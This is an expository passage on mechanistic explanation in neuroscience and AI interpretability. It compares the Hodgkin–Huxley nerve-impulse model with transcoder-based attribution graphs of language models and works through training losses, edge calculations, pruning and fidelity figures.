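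Adding detail makes the account less likely to be true, because each addition she asserts of Gemma might be false. If the two-step account has a probability of 0.6, and there is a 0.5 chance, given that it is right, that the Texas step happens in the layers she names, then the detailed account has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she instead adds no detail, but silences whatever in Gemma is supposed to carry "Texas" and finds that the network no longer answers "Austin", she has a reason to believe the account.

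Detail does help indirectly, because it gives researchers something to test. They can intervene on the layers she named, for example. Watson's proposal could be refuted because it was specific. It tied the order of the amino acids to the shapes of holes, and those shapes to the bases, so the similarity of ribosomal RNA across species counted against it. The vaguer claim that some RNA somehow determines the order would have been consistent with that evidence. It would also have been true, since messenger RNA carries the order, though through chemical pairing between bases rather than the shapes of holes. As Bokulich's account would lead us to expect, the abstract claim was right about the actual mechanism even though the detailed version described only a possible one.

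### Four interpretability results on the two scales

None of these philosophers was writing about attribution graphs, so the placements below extend their terms to new cases.

| Result | Support, as an account of the network | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph, untested | How-possibly | Sketch |
| Attribution graph after successful interventions | How-plausibly or better for the links tested, unchanged for the others | Sketch |
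| Heavily pruned graph, untested | How-possibly | Schema if only irrelevant parts were removed, otherwise a sketch with hidden gaps |
| Hand-built toy network | How-actually for itself, how-possibly for a large network | Complete for itself, at best a schema for a large network |

An untested attribution graph is more than a phenomenological model, because it proposes intermediate steps between "Dallas" and "Austin". It is also better constrained than a guess, since the transcoders learned from the network's internal values and the graph takes its attention patterns from the network. How-possibly still seems a fairer label than how-plausibly, because those constraints don't cover the steps inside each MLP, which the graph's distinctive claims are about. The graph is a sketch because it has acknowledged gaps, such as whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, which it marks with error nodes.

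A successful intervention adds support for the graph but leaves the graph itself unchanged. If suppressing the representation of Texas in the network removes "Austin" from the output, that supports the link between those two, but a hundred other edges may remain as conjectural as before. The result favours this account over a rival only if the experiment could have come out differently under the rival. Severe enough damage to the network would remove "Austin" whichever mechanism produced it, so that result wouldn't help decide between them. Even a thoroughly tested graph remains a sketch, because its error nodes leave part of the computation unexplained.

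Pruning means deleting the nodes and edges with the least influence so that a person can read what remains. If the deleted parts made no difference to the contrast in question, pruning is good abstraction and brings the graph closer to a schema. But many small influences can add up. Suppose that ten large features raise the score of "Austin" over "Houston" by 3 points in total, and 200 small ones each lower it by 0.005, or 1 point in total. The true margin is 2, but a graph pruned to the ten large features gives 3 and still predicts the right answer. On another prompt, the small features might have three times the effect, so that the two cities tie, and the pruned graph would not show why.

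A graph shows its error nodes but not its missing nodes, so a reader can't tell from the graph whether an omission is good abstraction or a hidden gap. How well supported a pruned graph is depends on what its author claims for it. Saying that these ten features are among those involved is a weaker and therefore safer claim than presenting the full graph, but an author who says they are the ones that matter is adding a claim that needs its own test.

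The toy network is the only one of the four whose mechanism nobody disputes, because its builder chose every weight. An account of how it works is a how-actually explanation, complete down to the arithmetic. But researchers seldom build toys for their own sake. As an account of Gemma, the scheme that packs five properties into two numbers is a how-possibly explanation of Forber's global kind. At best it is also a schema, with places for the properties, the directions and the cut-off that someone could try to fill with parts of the real network. Researchers can also test their methods on the toy by checking the results against a known answer, which they can't yet do with Gemma.

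## The dispute over the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse

The Hodgkin–Huxley model accurately predicts the electrical impulse in a nerve fibre. Some of its terms represent quantities Hodgkin and Huxley had measured separately in the fibre. Others are curves they fitted to their data and warned readers not to take literally. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model explains the impulse or only describes it.

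The nerve impulse, or action potential, is a brief reversal of the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane that travels along the cell's fibre, the axon. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied it in squid, which have an axon thick enough to take an electrode down the middle. Huxley (2002) recalls that the inside of the axon was about 45 millivolts (mV) negative at rest and about 40 mV positive at the peak of the impulse. They had no explanation for this result when they first published it.

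### Measuring the currents

Electrically charged atoms called ions carry current across the membrane. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the axon and tend to flow in, while potassium ions are more concentrated inside and tend to flow out. The voltage affects how easily each kind of ion can cross, and the ions that cross change the voltage. To break this loop, Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current is needed. The supplied current shows how much current the ions are carrying.

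The voltage clamp measures only the total current. To find out how much of it sodium carried, Hodgkin and Huxley replaced sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, a different positive ion, and compared the results. With little enough sodium outside, the sodium current flowed outwards instead of inwards, but it rose and fell over time in the same way. How easily sodium crosses the membrane therefore seemed to depend on the voltage and not on the current itself.

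When the inside of the axon suddenly became less negative, the membrane's conductance to sodium (how easily sodium crosses it) rose quickly and then fell, even though the clamp held the voltage steady. Its conductance to potassium rose more slowly and stayed high.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, combined these results in one equation for the total current I through a patch of membrane:

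I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l).

The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current, and a small leak of chloride and other ions. V is the voltage measured from its resting value. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents would each be zero, so each bracket gives the force driving the ions across the membrane. G_K and G_Na are the maximum conductances to potassium and sodium, and G_l is the constant conductance of the leak. The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1, so n⁴ is the fraction of the maximum potassium conductance in use at a given moment, and m³h is the corresponding fraction for sodium.

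The quantity n changes at the rate

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where α and β depend only on the voltage. If the voltage is held fixed, n settles at α/(α + β). At 38 mV above rest, for example, their fit gave α = 0.310 and β = 0.075 per millisecond, so n settles at about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 at rest. Since 0.3⁴ is about 0.008 and 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, the potassium conductance rises about fiftyfold while n doesn't even triple. With the unrounded values in their table, the rise is about 43-fold.

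Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to match the potassium conductance, which starts to rise only after a delay but falls without one. When n has climbed from 0 to 0.39 on its way to 1, n⁴ is only 0.02, so the conductance has hardly begun to rise. If n instead falls from 1 towards 0 for the same length of time, it reaches 0.61, but n⁴ is already down to 0.14. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

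Hodgkin and Huxley needed their model to make the sodium conductance fall after rising, so they included a variable, h, that decreases while m increases. A single variable with a more complicated equation might also have worked, but they chose two because these were simpler to apply to the data.

### Which terms had a measured counterpart

The sodium and potassium currents meet the 3M requirement well, under which terms in a model must have counterparts in the mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley could change the sodium current by changing the sodium concentration outside the axon, and observe the effect that the current has in the equation. They had also measured the membrane's capacity to hold charge, C, and found the same value whatever the size or direction of the voltage change.

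It is less clear whether the maximum conductances were measured. Arnon Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, classes them as directly measured, but Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 paper shows that they partly chose the potassium maximum, G_K. The potassium conductance was still rising slowly at the largest voltages, so they set its maximum about 20 per cent above the value they had measured at 100 mV, and called the assumptions behind this somewhat arbitrary. The leak term combines the currents of several ions, and its size varied a lot between axons.

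The quantities n, m and h did not correspond to anything that had been measured. Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical interpretation of them, but introduced it as "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". In this interpretation, potassium might cross the membrane only where four similar particles are all in a certain position. If n is the chance that any one of them is there, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. Sodium might need three activating particles in place and no blocking particle, which would give m³h.

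In an earlier version of their theory, Hodgkin and Huxley proposed that negatively charged molecules carried sodium ions across the membrane one at a time. This agreed reasonably well with the sodium current measured 0.2 milliseconds after a change in voltage. But it also implied that the carriers' own movement should produce a large outward current before the inward one began. The experiments showed no sign of a current that large, so the theory was wrong in its details even though it fitted the sodium measurements.

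The paper was less tentative about one physical claim. Hodgkin and Huxley thought it hard to avoid concluding that something in the membrane behaved as if it had a large charge. The sodium conductance grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 4 mV. If the conductance depended on a particle with a single charge moving in the membrane's electric field, the same increase would take about 25 mV. A particle with about six charges, or six particles acting together, would account for the difference. This argument used the steepness of a measured curve and didn't depend on whether the right power was three, four or six.

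### Predicting the impulse

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted all the constants to voltage-clamp records and then used the equations to calculate what an axon would do without the clamp. To find the speed of a travelling impulse, they tried different values, solving the equation step by step for each, until the calculated voltage returned to rest after the impulse instead of running off towards infinity. The equations also gave the shape and height of the impulse and the period afterwards when the axon is harder to excite. The calculated threshold for setting off an impulse was about 6 mV, against about 8 mV in the comparable experiments.

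The model made some errors too. Its calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the delay they had left slightly too short. The model also predicted too much potassium loss, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

Hodgkin and Huxley didn't adjust the constants to fit the impulse, so its shape was a real test of the model. But they wrote that equations of a very different form might have done equally well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively had in mind. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability (how readily the membrane lets ions through), in response to voltage, are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena that the equations fit.

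### Is the model an explanation?

Craver relies on the first of those two statements. He calls the equations for n, m and h phenomenological because they don't describe what changes the conductances. He compares them to the circles on circles in Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear without showing why they moved. He also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who says that the conductances could have come from lookup tables. Hodgkin and Huxley came close to this when they calculated the impulse, because they looked up α and β in tables with an entry for every millivolt.

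Craver's second argument is that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, like the flagpole formula, don't specify which quantities are causes and which are effects, so someone has to add the causal interpretation. This is a fair point about equations in general, but it is weaker here because the interpretation came from voltage-clamp experiments, which let Hodgkin and Huxley set the voltage and watch the conductances respond.

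Craver's conclusion is milder than the comparison with Ptolemy suggests. He grants that the equations, combined with what physiologists knew about ions and membranes, explain a good deal. He considers the combination a sketch of the mechanism, and the story about moving particles at most an account of how the mechanism could possibly work. Even the idea of a channel, a pore that lets ions through, remained controversial for years. According to the physiologist Bertil Hille, whom Craver quotes, prominent scientists at meetings between 1965 and 1973 asked anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications.

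Marcel Weber first defended the model as an explanation in a 2005 book. In *Causes without Mechanisms* (2006), he argues that it explains the nerve impulse despite its fitted terms and the false guesses about the mechanism. He relies on two criteria from the philosopher James Woodward. The model's generalizations are invariant, which means that they still hold when someone intervenes on the quantities they relate. The model is also modular, which means that an intervention can disrupt one of its relations without disrupting the others. Weber also argues that the explanation depends on physical laws. Craver replies that deriving a phenomenon from laws isn't enough to explain it.

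Weber's criteria fit the separate currents well, because experimenters could remove the sodium outside the axon without changing how potassium behaves. The criteria are harder to apply to m and h. In 1952, nobody could intervene on h while leaving m alone, because nobody knew what either one was. The equation divides the sodium term into two separate processes, but the experiments of the time could not show whether that division was correct.

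Kenneth Schaffner argues in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Systems Biology* that the equations matter because they describe the membrane at a level of detail that carries over to other nerve cells. The same general approach covers the many kinds of ion channel in nerve cells without specifying their molecular details. Schaffner quotes Hodgkin's Nobel lecture, in which Hodgkin said that he and Huxley had hoped for a definite molecular model until they realised that different mechanisms could lead to similar equations. Craver could treat that as a reason to deny that the equations are explanatory, but Schaffner thinks it helps to account for how widely they apply.

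The model's wide application doesn't prove that it explains the impulse, though, because an equation with enough adjustable constants can be made to fit many things. Hodgkin and Huxley expected that some of the constants would have to be very different in other tissues, since impulses there have such different shapes.

Jim Bogen agrees with Schaffner about what the equations are good for but sides with Craver on explanation. In *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model* (2006), he says much of their importance comes from their use in applying results from the squid axon to other neurons. In an earlier paper, *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* (2005), he argues that generalizations have important scientific uses other than explaining, so an equation can be valuable without being an explanation.

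Levy gives the most detailed reply to Craver. He thinks Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left out the structure of the molecules to show how the behaviour of the whole axon arises from many small events. They only needed to assume that the membrane contains many separate gates, each selective for one ion, and that each gate is open or closed with a probability that depends on the voltage and not on the other gates. On this reading, n⁴ is the fraction of potassium gates that are open, whatever opens them. If a patch of membrane has 10,000 gates and each is open with probability 0.41, about 4,100 will be open at any moment, give or take about 50, so the total current is smooth even though each gate opens at random.

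Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture in 1952. They argued against the carrier theory, and they noticed that temperature strongly affects how fast the sodium conductance rises but has little effect on how high it gets, as one would expect if warming makes gates open faster without adding new ones. Better evidence came in 1980, when Sigworth and Neher recorded the currents through single sodium channels. Each current switched on and off in steps, at random times, and the sum of several hundred of them looked like the current through a whole cell. Levy points out that this experiment didn't require knowing the channel's structure.

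Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also thinks that Craver and Bogen misread the 1952 paper, and that the model is causal. But Levy's account doesn't entirely answer Craver. Levy concedes that the model doesn't explain how a gate opens, and that Hodgkin and Huxley had at first hoped to find out. The model seems to have explained why the voltage rises and falls, by showing that a sodium current and then a potassium current produce it, but not why the conductances change as they do. Levy doubts that it helps to treat the dispute as one about which question the model answers. But it is hard to see how else the measured terms could count as explanatory without m³h counting too.

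### What later research found

Researchers later isolated the channels and worked out their structure. Some of what they found looks much like the particles that Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined. The potassium channel is made of four subunits, each with a section that responds to voltage, and all four change shape as the channel opens. So n⁴ does correspond to four similar parts. But the channel is a water-filled pore that twists open, and these parts don't travel from one side of the membrane to the other the way Hodgkin and Huxley imagined in 1952.

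Craver calls such agreements imperfect and "merely fortuitous". The history of the fourth power supports him that they are fortuitous. If Hodgkin and Huxley had had an easier way to calculate, they might well have chosen a fifth or sixth power, which would have fitted the delay better but suggested the wrong number of subunits. The fit was good evidence that several things have to happen before the channel opens, but poor evidence that there are exactly four.

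The sodium channel is harder to match to the equation, because it is a single protein with four similar sections, while the equation raises m to the third power. Physiologists now think the fourth section has more to do with inactivation, in which the channel stops conducting while the voltage is still raised, so the exponent of three may not be simply wrong.

The larger mistake was to treat inactivation as independent of activation. In the equations, the rate at which h changes does not depend on m. As Hodgkin and Huxley had suggested, the channel does have a blocking part, a piece of its protein that plugs the pore from the inside. But later experiments showed that this plug binds much more readily once the channel has started to open, and that most of the apparent effect of voltage on inactivation comes from its effect on opening. The variable h has something like a counterpart, which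 satisfies clause (a) of the 3M requirement, but the equation leaves out a causal relation between that counterpart and the counterpart of m, so it fails clause (b).

| Term | Basis in 1952 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sodium and potassium currents | Experiments that changed the sodium outside the axon | Different channels carry the two ions |
| n⁴ | A fit to the potassium curves, with the power kept low for convenience | Four subunits, all of which change shape |
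| m³ | A fit to the rise of the sodium conductance | Four similar sections, which seem to have different roles |
| h, independent of m | A choice between two ways of fitting the curves | A part that blocks the pore, but mostly after activation |

### Judging a replacement model term by term

The dispute concerns nerve cells, so applying it to replacement models is an inference. It suggests that asking whether a whole model explains a system can be the wrong question. Some of a model's terms can correspond to the mechanism while others merely fit the data, so each term needs its own evidence.

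A transcoder has both kinds of term, since its input and target output come from the network and its features come from fitting. Reproducing an MLP's output very accurately is no more evidence for a particular feature than the shape of the impulse was for four particles. The number of features is also partly a matter of convenience, as the fourth power was. The researchers' settings affect whether the transcoder has one feature for Texas or five, so finding five would be weak evidence that Gemma has five separate units for Texas, even if it later turned out that it does.

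Hodgkin and Huxley's mistake about h did little damage to the claim that sodium and potassium currents produce the impulse, because they had measured the two currents separately. An attribution graph is more vulnerable to a mistake about its features, because its edges depend on them. If the Texas feature has no counterpart in Gemma, the edge from it to "Austin" has no clear meaning as a claim about Gemma either. A test of the whole route from "Dallas" to "Austin" might not reveal this, because the network could carry the same influence in some other form.

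## How transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs are built

Building an attribution graph involves both approximation and exact arithmetic. Researchers first train a transcoder to imitate the network's MLPs and run it in their place. They then correct the resulting model so that it matches the network on one prompt, and calculate how the transcoder's features influence one another on that prompt.

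### Transcoders for a single layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They wanted to trace influence through an MLP, which is hard with sparse autoencoders because each autoencoder's features describe only one point in the network. The effect of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it runs through many neurons and changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but it wouldn't show whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames do it too.

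A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons, so its features connect directly to the features of later transcoders. At a single token position, the edge between two features is f_i (d_i · r_j). Only f_i, the first feature's activation, depends on the prompt. The dot product of the write and read directions is fixed after training, so it describes the connection between the two features on any text.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained each transcoder to minimise

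loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + …),

where x is the vector entering the MLP and T(x) is the transcoder's output. The squared distance measures how badly the transcoder reproduces the MLP. The sum of the activations is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the transcoder from using many features at once, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With a larger λ, fewer features are active and the reconstruction gets worse. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on a token.

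In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. They judged each feature by the text that activated it most strongly. A clear pattern in that text makes a feature easier to label, but it isn't evidence that the MLP contains a matching part.

### Cross-layer transcoders

In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because networks often keep strengthening the same information from one layer to the next. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT used only features in the first layer. In example graphs for a single prompt, the average path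 from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that take place in the network. In the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the reinforcement also happens in the network, the CLT is unfaithful to the mechanism. It would then fail Kaplan and Craver's clause (b), because it would leave out a causal relation.

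Let x_ℓ be the vector that enters the MLP at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the vector that leaves it. The CLT's encoder turns x_ℓ into a list of feature activations,

f_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where each row of the matrix E_ℓ is one feature's read direction. JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds the feature's threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.8 becomes 0 and an input of 1.3 stays 1.3.

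The decoder then estimates the MLP's output by adding up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} f_1 + D_{2→ℓ} f_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} f_ℓ.

Each column of D_{k→ℓ} is the direction that one feature from layer k writes at layer ℓ, so a feature has one read direction and a separate write direction for every layer it writes to. The network that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 18 layers, 17 of which contain an MLP, so a feature that reads at the first MLP has 17 write directions and a feature that reads at the last has one.

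They trained the CLT to minimise the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

reconstruction loss = the sum over layers of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ × the sum over all features of tanh(c ‖d_i‖ f_i).

Here ‖d_i‖ is the length of all of feature i's write directions concatenated into one vector, and c is another setting. Because the penalty includes this length, the CLT can't reduce it by shrinking an activation and lengthening the write directions to compensate. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. It is about 0.76 when c‖d_i‖f_i is 1 and about 0.995 when c‖d_i‖f_i is 3. A strongly active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features.

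The reconstruction loss covers every layer, so the CLT has to match each MLP's output and not only the final prediction. The largest CLT for the 18-layer network had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial network from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

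The number of features that represent a layer depends partly on the training method. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available 36-layer network. Their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring features on each token, across all layers, instead of penalising activity. Layer 16 ended up with about 14 active features per token and layer 36 with fewer than one. An alternative that gives every layer the same share assigns ten to each. Its overall reconstruction error was only slightly higher (27.6% instead of 27.1%), so reconstruction error gives little reason to think that either allocation matches how the network divides up its work.

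### Three objects built from a transcoder

The replacement model is the original network with its MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's estimates. It can run on any text. Its attention layers work as usual, but they and the features in later layers read from a residual stream that already contains the CLT's errors, so the errors can compound. During training, the CLT receives only values from the original network, so it doesn't learn to handle these errors.

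The local replacement model belongs to a single prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, build one for an image generator called FLUX.1 and describe the construction as three substitutions, none of which changes the output on the chosen input:

- Normalization rescales the stream by dividing it by a number calculated from the stream itself. The local replacement model reuses the number from the original run.
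- Attention calculates how much each position takes from the others. The local replacement model reuses those proportions too.
- The transcoder replaces each MLP, and a stored correction makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output on this input.

Mazur and colleagues store a correction for the tiny rounding differences that arise when they recalculate attention in a different way. After these substitutions, every value passed from one layer to the next is the same as in the original run.

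An attribution graph records the influences inside a local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the stored corrections (as error nodes) and the most likely output tokens. People usually read a pruned version of the graph.

| Object | What is exact | What is approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | Its attention and normalization components are the network's own | The MLP outputs and everything calculated from them, including the prediction |
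| Local replacement model | Its internal values and its output on the one prompt | Its response to any change in the prompt or in the internal values |
| Pruned attribution graph | The size of each remaining edge, as a fact about the local replacement model | The total input to each node, since some contributions are missing |

No entry in the middle column is about the steps inside the network's MLPs. The edges are exact only as measurements of the local replacement model. Similarly, Hodgkin and Huxley could solve their equations accurately without knowing whether m³h described the membrane correctly.

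### How to calculate an edge

An edge measures how much one node adds to the input of another. For features s and t, Ameisen and colleagues calculate

A_{s→t} = f_s × the sum over layers ℓ of r_t · (J_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}),

where f_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and r_t is the direction that t reads. The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the layer just before t. The new quantity is J_ℓ, a Jacobian, which is a table of the rates at which each output of a calculation changes with each input. For the calculation 3u + 2v, the Jacobian is the pair 3 and 2. In the edge formula, J_ℓ gives the rate at which the stream at t's position changes when something is added to the stream at s's position after layer ℓ.

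In the unmodified network these rates would vary with the size of the addition, because attention, normalization and the MLPs are all nonlinear. The researchers therefore freeze all three while calculating the Jacobian. Attention then only copies and adds in fixed proportions, and normalization only divides by a fixed number. They freeze the MLP outputs because the features already stand in for the MLPs, so an influence that passes through an MLP appears in the graph as a path through another feature.

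The remaining routes are all linear. A feature's contribution can stay in the residual stream at its own position, or attention can carry it to a later position, possibly through several heads in turn. The Jacobian sums these routes. The frozen proportions show how much information attention moved, but not why.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the stream has only two dimensions and every normalization divisor is 1. In the Dallas prompt, a Texas feature is active at the word "Dallas" and a Houston feature is active at the last word, "in". Both affect an Austin feature in layer 5 that reads the stream at "in". The Austin feature's read direction is (2, 1) and its threshold is 1.

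The Texas feature reads at layer 2 and has an activation of 4. It writes (0.5, 0) at layer 2, (0.2, 0.1) at layer 3 and something at layer 4 as well. Only one attention head carries information from "Dallas" to "in". It is in layer 4, it takes a proportion of 0.5, and it copies the vector without changing its direction. The Jacobian therefore halves what the feature writes at layers 2 and 3. It is zero for what the feature writes at layer 4, because a layer's MLP output enters the stream after that layer's attention has run. The edge is

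4 × [0.5 × (0.5, 0) · (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0.2, 0.1) · (2, 1)] = 4 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 3.

The Houston feature reads at layer 3 and has an activation of 2. It is already at the right position, so the Jacobian leaves its contributions as they are. It writes (0.1, −0.4) at layer 3 and (0, −0.1) at layer 4, which gives the edge

2 × [(0.1, −0.4) · (2, 1) + (0, −0.1) · (2, 1)] = 2 × (−0.2 − 0.1) = −0.6.

If the prompt's tokens contribute 0.5 directly and the error nodes contribute 0.3, the Austin feature's total input is 3 − 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 3.2. This exceeds the threshold of 1, so the feature activates with a value of 3.2.

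The edges into a feature always add up exactly to its input before the threshold is applied, but the feature is off when that sum is below the threshold. If the Texas feature's activation had been 1 instead of 4, its edge to the Austin feature would have been 0.75 and the total 0.95. That is below the threshold, so the Austin feature would have been off and added nothing to the score for "Austin".

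### Pruning the graph

A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. In the example, the inputs to the Austin feature have absolute values of 3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so the Texas feature's share is 68%. The Houston feature's share is 14%, even though it inhibits the Austin feature. If the Austin feature had a 50% share of the input to the output token "Austin", the Texas feature's influence along that path would be 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34. The researchers add up these products over all paths from a node to the output.

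They then keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total influence, and enough edges to cover about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and lowers by about 20% the score for how much behaviour the graph explains. The score is calculated from the graph's own edges, based on how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. The drop therefore does not mean that the pruned graph predicts the network's answer 20% less often.

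Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary and were set by hand to keep graphs readable. With the usual threshold of 0.8, the graph for one prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.95, it had 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

Pruning settings differ between papers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps edges that cover 95% of the edge effect on the output. For the image generator, the default settings of Mazur and colleagues removed only a little over half of the nodes. A node may therefore be missing because of the settings, so its absence isn't evidence that the corresponding part of the network is unimportant.

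### How often the outputs agree

The replacement model has no stored corrections, so its agreement with the network could have been low. Ameisen and colleagues reported a 50% match for the 18-layer network, using their largest CLT and testing only tokens that the network predicted correctly with under 80% confidence. The confidence limit removed easy tokens, on which agreement would probably have been higher. The test also excluded every token that the network got wrong, so 50% isn't an estimate for ordinary text.

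Other groups published much higher figures in 2026. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how four Qwen-3 networks store and retrieve facts about a user. Their replacement models, built from single-layer transcoders, chose the same top token as the networks on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so the lowest and highest scores were 146 and 148 matches out of 150.

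Mao and colleagues' prompts end partway through a fixed piece of structured text, and in one task the network only has to choose one of four commands. With so few plausible next tokens, agreement is easier. They also don't say whether they added the stored corrections back for this test. If they did, agreement would have been near-perfect however inaccurate the transcoders were.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a network with a version of it trained further in step-by-step reasoning. They kept the original network's MLPs and trained transcoders to supply only the difference that the further training made. Over 5 million tokens, the combination matched the reasoning network's top token 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 61% for the original network alone. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues trained their transcoders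 partly on the final output.

Some newer papers report unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to reproduce. These include Zhuo and colleagues' paper and *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs.

| Source | Network | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research network | CLT in place of all MLPs, on tokens predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | Same top token in 50% of cases |
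| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Single-layer transcoders, on 150 structured prompts per network | Same top token in 97.3–98.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 7-billion-weight reasoning network | Transcoders added to another network's MLPs, over 5 million tokens | Same top token in 86.4–90.8% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT with 360 active features per token | 27% unexplained variance |
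| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs at low L0 | About 20–30% unexplained variance |

The figures in the table can't be ranked, because the researchers used different networks and different text, and may have given the transcoders different inputs during the test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three procedures. Researchers can replace one MLP at a time, replace them all but feed every transcoder the values from the original network, or replace them all and let each transcoder receive a stream that contains the errors of earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues used the third procedure for their 50% figure. A transcoder with modest errors could do well on the first two procedures and badly on the third.

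Researchers also can't convert unexplained variance into a rate of matching tokens, because the two measures can favour different surrogates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a test on Google's Gemma 3 4B in which the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for the result. This method matched the network's probabilities for all possible next tokens more closely than transcoders did, although it left much more variance unexplained. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, since the researchers trained the correction partly to match those probabilities. Still, some of the variance that transcoders explain seems to have little effect on the network's predictions.

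### Why exact agreement on one prompt is guaranteed

The local replacement model matches the network perfectly on its prompt because it includes stored corrections. If y is an MLP's output on the prompt and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate, the correction is y − ŷ. The local replacement model uses ŷ + (y − ŷ), which equals y however inaccurate the estimate is, so the rise from 50% to a perfect match doesn't mean the estimates have improved.

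Suppose one number in the MLP's output is 2.0. A good transcoder might give 1.9, with a correction of 0.1, and a very bad one might give −5, with a correction of 7. With the correction added, both local replacement models give exactly 2.0. A transcoder with no active features would also match the MLP exactly, because the correction would be the MLP's entire output.

The match is therefore not evidence that the two share a mechanism. A local replacement model for the Dallas prompt would give "Austin" exactly the same probability as Gemma does, whether Gemma finds Texas first or stores Dallas and Austin as a pair.

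Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated curve with a simpler one that agrees with it at a chosen point. At x = 3, for example, the line 6x − 9 has the same value and slope as the curve x². The line stays close to the curve near that point (9.6 and 9.61 at x = 3.1) but is less accurate farther away (27 and 36 at x = 6). The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the local replacement model, because its stored corrections are constants, which guarantee that the values agree but have no effect on the slope. If none of a transcoder's features were active on the prompt and none became active as the input changed, its layer would give the right output on the prompt and the same output for every other input.

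## Error nodes and frozen attention as gaps in the explanation

An attribution graph leaves out part of what the network did on the prompt. Some of each MLP's output is missing because the transcoders failed to reproduce it, and error nodes mark where this happened. The graph also takes the network's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one word to another, and no node marks that omission.

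Craver's worry about filler terms helps identify which gaps matter. A filler term marks a place in a mechanism without specifying what happens there, and people can mistake its label for an explanation. An error node is a filler term that carries little of this risk, because few people would take the word "error" for an account of what the network did.

### A feature that gets a third of its input from an error node

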